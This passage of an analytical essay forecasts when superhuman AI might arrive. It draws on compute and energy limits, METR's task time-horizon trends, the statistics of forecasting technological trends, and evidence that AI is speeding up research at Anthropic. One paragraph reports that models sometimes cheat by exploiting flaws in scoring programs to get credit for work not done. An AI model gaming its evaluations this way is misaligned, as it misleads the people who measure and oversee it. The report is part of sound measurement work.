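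Training compute has grown mainly because companies spend more. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a fixed budget buys about 1.3 times as much each year. For training compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, the cost of the largest run has to rise about 2.7-fold a year, and for 5-fold growth it has to rise almost 4-fold. Cotra assumed a run costing $1 billion in 2025, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls too high. Starting from $1 billion, growth of 2.7-fold a year brings the cost to $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP, in less than six years. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, unless a government or a group of companies decides to devote a much larger share of national income to a single model.

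Today's growth in training compute can't plausibly continue for 30 years. Compute would rise by a factor of 5 × 10^16, and cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only about 4,000. The rest would have to come from higher spending, so the largest training run would cost ten trillion times what it costs now, more than the whole world economy could pay for.

Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose the largest run now draws 200 megawatts and chips do 40% more operations per unit of energy each year. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run in 2036 would draw about 2,500 gigawatts, roughly 70% of the electricity the world generates today. The supply of chips can't rise that quickly either, because only a handful of factories make the most advanced ones and a new factory takes years to build.

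Text written by people is also running short. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Cotra equates to about 100 billion seconds of reading. Her short-horizon anchor implies 10^31 ÷ 10^16 = 10^15 seconds of experience, ten thousand times as much and probably more than all usable text could provide. Developers can turn to video, AI-written text, or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. These may work well, but they may also be less efficient. The discussion of *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* includes an estimate that reinforcement learning is currently between a thousand and a million times less efficient than learning from existing text.

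Algorithmic progress doesn't face a budget limit of this kind. But a commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) observed that more hardware lets researchers run more experiments, so slower hardware growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

### The model with two rates of growth

We can now estimate the supply for the years that matter and compare it with Cotra's anchors. To keep the calculation short, we replace each of her curves with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on her middle estimate, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This simplification keeps her weights and middle estimates.

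Both cases start from effective compute of 10^29 in 2026. In the first, it keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. In the second, it grows at that rate until 2030 and then slows to 1.8-fold a year. The slower rate assumes that spending on the largest training run only keeps up with an economy growing 3% a year, while hardware and algorithms each improve at the rate Cotra assumed, doubling every two and a half years.

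In the second case, effective compute in 2046 is about 10^37.2, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate. If that anchor is right, there is an 82% chance that this is enough compute. The anchor has a weight of 30%, so it adds 24.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The other anchors add 5.0 (lifetime), 19.6 (short horizon), 8.9 (genome), 5.9 (long horizon) and 1.0 (evolution), for a total of 65%.

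The same sum gives a 10% chance that 10^29 operations, the supply in 2026, would already be enough. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so we should remove that 10% and rescale the rest, which lowers the estimate from 65% to (65 − 10) ÷ 90, or 61%.

| Year | Effective compute if growth continues | Chance it is enough | Effective compute if growth slows in 2030 | Chance it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
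| 2036 | 10^39 | 73% | 10^35 | 41% |
| 2046 | 10^50 | 89% | 10^37 | 61% |
| 2056 | 10^60 | 89% | 10^40 | 75% |

The probability in the first case stops at 89% because Cotra's "none of these" never comes true in the model, however much computing people can afford. That case would require impossible budgets, so its later rows are best read as upper limits. In the second case, the supply of computing grows by four orders of magnitude in the four years to 2030 and by less than seven in the next 26 years. So a large part of the probability falls in the next few years, and a 30-year projection that extends recent growth exaggerates how much the later decades add.

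Even in the pessimistic second case, hardware becomes more than a thousand times cheaper between 2030 and 2056. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. Alexander replied that AI may arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the breakdown would not matter much. Both points have some force. If effective compute stopped growing in 2030, there would be a 28% chance of it ever being enough, all due to growth in the four years until then.

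The amount of computing power needed matters more than exactly when growth slows. If every anchor is too low by a factor of 100,000, perhaps because gains on benchmarks haven't carried over to harder abilities, and growth slows in 2030, the chance falls to about 27% by 2046 and 47% by 2056. That factor is small compared with the gap between Cotra's own anchors.

Computing power therefore gives decent support to the claim that superhuman AI is more likely than not by 2056, but no support to the claim that it is nearly certain. That support also depends on brute-force training working at all and on somebody being allowed to do it. *Updating my AI timelines* reports a median of 2037 from a model of this sort, but an overall median of 2047 after allowing for regulation, catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong.

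## What do measured trends in AI ability imply over 20 to 30 years?

Cotra's model depends on how much computing power transformative AI would take, and plausible guesses differ by a factor of about ten trillion. We can avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can do and projecting the measurements forward, but it is hard to find something we can measure for long enough. Models soon score close to 100% on any benchmark (a standard test of AI ability), so researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on different tests can't go on one trend line. High scores also don't always mean that models are broadly useful. By 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

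### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, avoids this problem by measuring every task on one scale, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the later version.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a programmer about a second and the hardest take many hours. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average that suits numbers differing by large factors). METR then gives each task to an AI model six times, with software that lets the model use a computer. Models fail more often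 on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(t) is one half when t equals h.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope b of about 0.6, which is gentle enough that the model fails at some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

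A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the AI can work unaided. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

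### The series so far

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.6 are the rounded ones in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 240-fold, which is nearly eight doublings in about three years, or one every four to five months.

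Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models they include. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Dror Poleg, a writer who tracks the results, reports that METR's later fits give about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while *METR Time Horizons* estimates about three and a half months for recent models. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

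METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but a work week is only 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, which would fit the earlier trend.

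The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on METR's tasks alone. Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing both so that they best explain which models did well on which tests. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models took both. The index has risen by 14 points a year since the end of 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, by METR's estimate in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

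An index point is hard to interpret by itself, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index grows 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it grows 16.4. These doubling times agree well with METR's recent figures, though they aren't independent confirmation, since the rule comes from the models that METR tested. They do suggest that progress continued after METR began to run out of hard tasks.

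Scores on single benchmarks have risen even more abruptly. The top score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in only nine months. Steady progress would produce much the same apparent acceleration. Suppose the odds of solving a problem, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise by a fixed factor each month. Going from 2% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 33, and going from 40% to 94% multiplies them by about 24. A steadily improving model would therefore take somewhat longer to get from 2% to 40% than from 40% to 94%, and its score would barely rise for much of that first stretch. Todd says that his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated this. Once a model scores 94%, the test can measure little further progress, and nobody has written tests that would challenge an AI in 2046.

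### From 16 hours to a thousand work-years

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so a 40-year career is about 80,000 hours. A thousand work-years is about 2 million hours, or what a company of 200 people works in five years. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026. Reaching a horizon of T hours from there takes log₂(T/16) doublings. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2030 and every 42 months (six times as long) after that.

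| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years | Slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-year | 7.0 | 2.3 years (2028) | 4.1 years (2030) | 14 years (2040) | 2030 |
| Career | 12.3 | 4.1 years (2030) | 7.2 years (2033) | 25 years (2051) | 2047 |
| Thousand work-years | 16.9 | 5.6 years (2032) | 9.9 years (2036) | 34 years (2060) | 2063 |

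Forecasts for the next 30 years are less sensitive to errors in the doubling time than forecasts for the next three. A prediction that AI will do year-long tasks by the middle of 2029 comes true if the doubling time is four months but fails if it is seven, and METR's data are consistent with either. For AI to do career-long tasks by 2056, the doubling time only has to average less than about 29 months, which is seven times the recent doubling time. For 2046, it has to average less than about 20 months.

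Even a large overestimate of AI's current ability would also shift the forecast by only a few years if growth stays fast. If the real figure were about ten minutes instead of 16 hours, roughly a hundredfold error, AI would need 6.6 more doublings. These would add a little over two years at four months per doubling, but 13 years at two years per doubling. An overestimate and a slowdown could therefore together move the career mark past 2056, even if neither would do so alone.

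The recent trend can't last 20 years. That would mean 60 more doublings, which would bring the horizon to millions of years of work by everyone now employed in the world, and that isn't a meaningful task length. The trend doesn't need to last that long, because the horizon would reach the length of a human career after about 12 more doublings. It already doubled 11 times between the original ChatGPT and Mythos Preview.

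The last column assumes that growth has already returned to the older doubling time of seven months, and then slows sixfold because spending on computing power can't keep multiplying. Career-long tasks then arrive in 2047, just too late for the two-decade version of the claim, and tasks of a thousand work-years arrive after 2056. If growth slowed at the end of 2028 instead, career-long tasks would arrive in 2057. If the doubling time stayed at four months until the end of 2030 and then rose to 24 months, AI would reach career-long tasks in 2030 and thousand-year tasks in about 2038. So whether the claim comes true could depend more on progress in the next few years than in the following twenty.

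### How far can anyone trust a technological trend?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such projections have worked. They collected 66 series of costs and prices for products such as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in each series, they projected the recent trend using only the data up to that year, then compared the projection with what happened. They limited the projections to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts.

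Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the noise is the difference between a given year's change and that average. Each deviation shifts the cost permanently, so later progress starts from the new level. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treats deviations as temporary, with cost soon returning to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average.

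The model also has a formula for how wrong a forecast should be. Suppose we estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and project τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of the yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from new surprises that pile up over time, and the τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift at the start. With m = 5, the value Farmer and Lafond used for most of their tests, the typical error is about 3 times the yearly noise after 3 years and 20 times after 30 years. The error grows less than sevenfold while the predicted change grows tenfold. A 30-year forecast is therefore much less accurate about where a technology will end up, but slightly more accurate in proportion to the distance it is supposed to travel. (Good years also tend to follow good years in their data, which makes the errors larger than this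 simple version implies.)

We can apply the same formula to time horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, with yearly noise roughly three-quarters of the yearly drift. If time horizons fluctuate in the same proportion, double every seven months on average, and have seven years of data behind them, the formula gives AI a 27% chance of doing year-long tasks by the middle of 2029, but a 95% chance of doing career-long tasks by 2046 and a 97% chance by 2056. The long-range forecast is much more likely to be right, even with permanent shocks and an uncertain growth rate.

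But 95% is too high. Farmer and Lafond studied product costs rather than machine abilities, and none of their 53 technologies improved as fast as time horizons. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. They also left out 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, and METR's chart similarly gets attention because it rises so steeply. Their error estimates include past changes of trend, but AI progress is unusually vulnerable because it depends on spending that has to slow down. The calculation shows that ordinary bad luck is unlikely to delay career-long tasks past 2056, but it doesn't measure the chance of something out of the ordinary.

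The usual worry is an S-curve, which a logistic formula describes:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Far below the ceiling L, y grows by nearly the same percentage every year, as in exponential growth. It reaches half the ceiling in year t₀ and then levels off. Bacteria in a dish grow like this, and so does the share of households that own a refrigerator. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it sees no sign of a slowdown. With data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, since an S-curve and an exponential look alike until the slowdown begins.

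Some long-running trends in computer chips have lasted longer than others. The number of components on a chip kept doubling for more than 50 years after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noticed the pattern, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, also grew exponentially for decades. It stalled in about 2005 because faster chips overheated, and it has less than doubled since. Manufacturers then kept improving computers by putting several processors on each chip.

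A long trend is often a chain of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one stops producing gains. AI may have begun such a chain. Todd lists four sources of progress, all of which he thinks are still working. Developers train larger models on more data, improve them by trial and error, let them compute for longer before they answer, and give them software for using tools. Progress can continue if only one of these, or a successor, keeps working, but a successor is not guaranteed.

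Nuclear power and solar cells, Farmer and Lafond's example, both entered practical use in the late 1950s. Allowing for inflation, solar modules became about 2,300 times cheaper by 2013, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. For decades experts underestimated future nuclear costs by a factor of about three. In 1960 an investor had no cost trend to help predict which technology would do better. AI forecasters at least have several years of measured improvement to work from.

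### How much do the measurements overstate?

METR has few very long tasks, and Cotra, who now works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human completion times for these are also more often guesses than measurements. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artifact. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes the shape of the fitted curve, a new model needs to solve little more than one additional task to land on the trend line.

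These objections seriously undermine any exact figure for one model but only slightly weaken the long-range projection. An interval from 5 to 66 hours covers fewer than four doublings, or about 15 months at the recent pace. Cotra's experience also doesn't suggest that METR's staff have been inflating expectations. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

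In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased group of METR's peers. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long experts need, because the people it hires are new to each project, while a professional at work already knows it. If every time were ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too long as well, and the doubling time would be unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. It could well be, since knowing a project probably saves more time on a week's work than on a minute's.

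Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get credit for work they haven't done. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it corrects the scores, but it may still miss some. If a fifth of the apparent successes on tasks near the horizon were undetected cheating, the true success rate there would be 40% instead of 50%. If success fell with task length as it does for Opus 4.5, the real horizon would then be half as long as the measured one, a difference of one doubling. Undetected cheating would matter more if it became more common with each new model, because some of the measured growth would then come from increased cheating.

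### Half right is not reliable

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a very low bar. An accountant who got only half of all tax returns right would soon be out of work. METR replies that the trend at 80% success is very similar to the trend at 50%, and that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much longer it would take to meet Marcus's standard. If the slope for Opus 4.5 holds at high success rates, the model's time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success shrinks to about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. Going from seven seconds to five hours takes about 11 doublings. If later models have the same slope, they would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after 50% if the horizon doubles every four months,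 or 23 years after if it doubles every two years. People don't reach 99% on such tasks either, and METR ignores their failures when it calculates human times.

Data from real work make the growth rate less certain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed its own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these tasks as three and six hours long and fit METR's curve to the percentages, the 50% horizon grows from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 17 minutes, doubling every 19 months.

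Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the same company's data. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments, and at nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher. A fixed gap of this size would delay every milestone by about five doublings, or under two years at the recent pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because reliability on real work improves much more slowly than benchmark scores do.

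This is the most serious evidence against projecting METR's trend. If we start from 17 minutes in October 2026 and allow 19 months per doubling, AI would do year-long tasks with 80% reliability in about 2047 and career-long tasks in about 2055. These dates would put superhuman AI near the end of the 20-to-30-year period or beyond it. They rest on seven months of data from one company and on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The actual doubling time could easily be 10 months, or 40. Still, we can't assume that a four-month doubling time on benchmarks applies to dependable office work.

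### Tidy tasks

Part of the gap comes from METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. Drawing on METR's own list of differences from normal work, Witkin notes that the model doesn't have to deal with other people or AI agents, it seldom has to conserve resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR agrees that these differences matter. Its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

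METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. These gaps matter less in a long-range forecast, because a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings to reach today's leading level, and those would take three to six years at the measured rates. However, METR could only study fields where researchers can score the answers.

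METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. These results cover only the models of 2026, so METR will have to repeat the tests to measure how fast models are improving at such tasks.

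Another METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compared how much people and AI agents have to spend for the same improvement, rather than scoring tasks as pass or fail. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. In METR's tests generally, agents are cheaper than people on small budgets but fall behind as the budget grows. A model that can do a week's work may therefore not get five times as much done in five weeks, at least on a problem where others have already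 found the easy improvements. The newer models did better than the older ones, however.

### Which horizon would be enough?

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon would amount to human-level AI. A career and a thousand work-years are convenient thresholds, but we have no theory showing that an AI that reaches them can do everything a person can.

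METR's definition of a task suggests that the thousand-year mark is probably long enough to indicate superhuman AI. Under that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because anyone could divide them up. Large human projects are partly divisible too, so thousands of engineers can design an airliner together without any of them carrying out a thousand-year task. An AI with a thousand-year horizon would be doing something no individual has ever done. The 40-year career mark may already be higher than human-level AI requires, since hardly anyone works on a single problem for that long without help.

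If task length is the right measure, even a large error in the threshold for human-level AI causes only a short delay while growth is fast. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of a million years rather than a thousand. Reaching it would take ten more doublings, or a little over three years at four months each. If each doubling took two years, the delay would be 20 years, and human-level AI would not arrive until about 2080.

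Task length may be the wrong thing to measure. A model could complete ever longer tasks that other people had specified and still be poor at deciding which tasks were worth doing. If so, no number of doublings on METR's chart would amount to human-level AI. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR is slight evidence for this. The rapid rise in real research tasks completed at OpenAI counts somewhat against it, since that work is less tidy than METR's tasks. For the period to 2056, the exact doubling time on benchmarks matters less than whether judgement and reliability also improve, even if they lag several years behind the abilities that are easy to test.

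## How much sooner would superhuman AI come if AI does the research?

When we extend a trend, we assume that progress will continue at a steady rate or slow down. It could also speed up, because improving AI is intellectual work and AI keeps getting better at intellectual work. I. J. Good, whose predicted dates of 1978 and 1994 both proved too early, gave the classic statement of this idea in a 1965 essay. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

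Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't show how soon such a machine will exist. In the present version, the loop could start earlier, with an AI that was good only at AI research, and its successors might then gain the remaining abilities quickly. METR (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI does this research, and that other people doubt the effect would be so large. AI that merely helps human researchers could also speed up progress. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI does all the research.

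### When the loop sustains itself

AI that improves AI causes a self-sustaining explosion only if each gain in AI raises research output by more than it makes the next gain harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work.

A small extension of the equation that Davidson used for research in general makes this exact:

g = δ × L^λ × C^(1−λ) × A^(−β)

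Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and g is its growth rate. L is the amount of research labour, human or machine, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with computing power. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant.

Now suppose that AI does all the labour and the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so L grows in proportion to A^s. If a doubling of efficiency just buys twice as many researchers of the same ability, s is 1. If they also become more capable, s is higher. The growth rate is then proportional to

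A^(sλ − β)

and the condition for the loop to sustain itself is sλ > β. When it holds, every gain makes the next one come faster. When sλ is smaller than β, progress slows down again, even though machines are doing all the work.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a year. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, then take ten years if sλ equals β, a little under six years if sλ is 0.2 larger than β, and about 20 years if it is 0.2 smaller.

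We can estimate β roughly from the years before AI helped much. Suppose a company's research staff grew 1.5-fold a year and its computing power for experiments grew 3.6-fold, while its algorithms became three times as efficient every year. If labour and computing power matter equally (λ = 0.5), that steady pace implies ideas were getting harder to find at a rate of β ≈ 0.77. The loop then needs s above 1.54, which means every doubling of efficiency has to raise the useful work of the AI researchers about 2.9-fold. Running more copies of the same researcher wouldn't be enough. But if labour counts for 70% (λ = 0.7), the same growth figures give β ≈ 0.61, and s only has to exceed 0.87, which more copies could achieve. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these cases, and the staff growth figure is only a guess.

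A loop that fails the condition could still speed up progress a great deal. Full automation might give a company the equivalent of a vastly larger staff overnight, so the first doubling could take one month instead of the seven or eight it takes when algorithms triple each year. If sλ then fell short of β by 0.2, each doubling would take longer than the last, but ten doublings would still take only about 20 months, compared with more than six years at the old rate.

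### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, people argued about the loop with almost no data from inside the companies. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Zvi's extracts from the report, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, data on algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

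The main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and Anthropic is now progressing at about 1.9 times its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

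People still run AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a report's conclusion that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of these obstacles changed several times during the project.

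METR itself names several ways the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks with clear right answers, on which models improve fastest, so it may overstate general progress. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was a quarter higher than measured, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. On the other hand, AI may be about to take over more of the research, in which case a figure for October 2026 is already too low.

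Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Much of the acceleration also comes from models the public has never used. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an unchanged rate otherwise.

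Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. But METR takes no payment for its work, though it accepts access to models, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Exaggeration by Anthropic therefore seems less of a worry than ordinary error. METR had many kinds of data, but they came from one company and covered only about a year of faster growth.

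### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. She estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version.

Cotra divides growth in effective compute into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. Only algorithms sped up, so they have to supply all the extra growth. If they used to provide half of the growth, doubling total growth requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they used to provide two-thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

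Then she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to finding better algorithms (λ = 0.5 in the equation above). Without extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which means roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress use up easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. She raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

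A tenfold gain here means that the staff do ten days' work in one, as if they thought, talked and did everything else ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies Cotra's method, without its final step, to METR's range of plausible speed-ups, attributing all of the acceleration to AI and half of the earlier growth to algorithms.

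| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed if λ = 0.7 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 214 times |

The step that Cotra treats most briefly, that ideas get harder to find as progress accumulates, can matter even more. With β at 0.77 and λ at 0.5, four months of doubled progress would multiply the labour needed to sustain it by about 3.4, and a full year by about 38. Starting from her figure of 4 to 9 times, the labour needed would be roughly 13 to 30 times after four months and 150 to 340 times after a year. Nobody at Anthropic claims a gain in the hundreds. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than these values imply, or AI labour began to drive the acceleration only recently, or AI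 labour drives less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Cotra says her figure agrees well with what the staff report. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, which The Indian Express notes is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Also, while people still direct the research, a project can run ten times as fast only if it takes a tenth of the human time it used to, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next. It is hard to see how AI that mostly assists could save that much time.

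Other evidence on labour suggests a smaller gain, though most of it is older. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but assuming the new code is as good as the old, every economic model he tried implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published before METR's report, the writer thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely and said that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines.

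The best estimate from this evidence seems to be a gain of between 3 and 10, with more direct support for the lower half of that range. Any gain in that range is large for AI that can't yet do the most important research alone.

### What forecasters concluded

Several people moved their forecasts years earlier because of the report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 and now expects one in 2027, according to his announcement, which Zvi quotes. His colleagues agree, barring a deliberate slowdown. They calculate that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and they give the report as the main reason for their new forecast. Kokotajlo had thought that benchmark trends would, if anything, probably slow, and had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that happened at about 4%.

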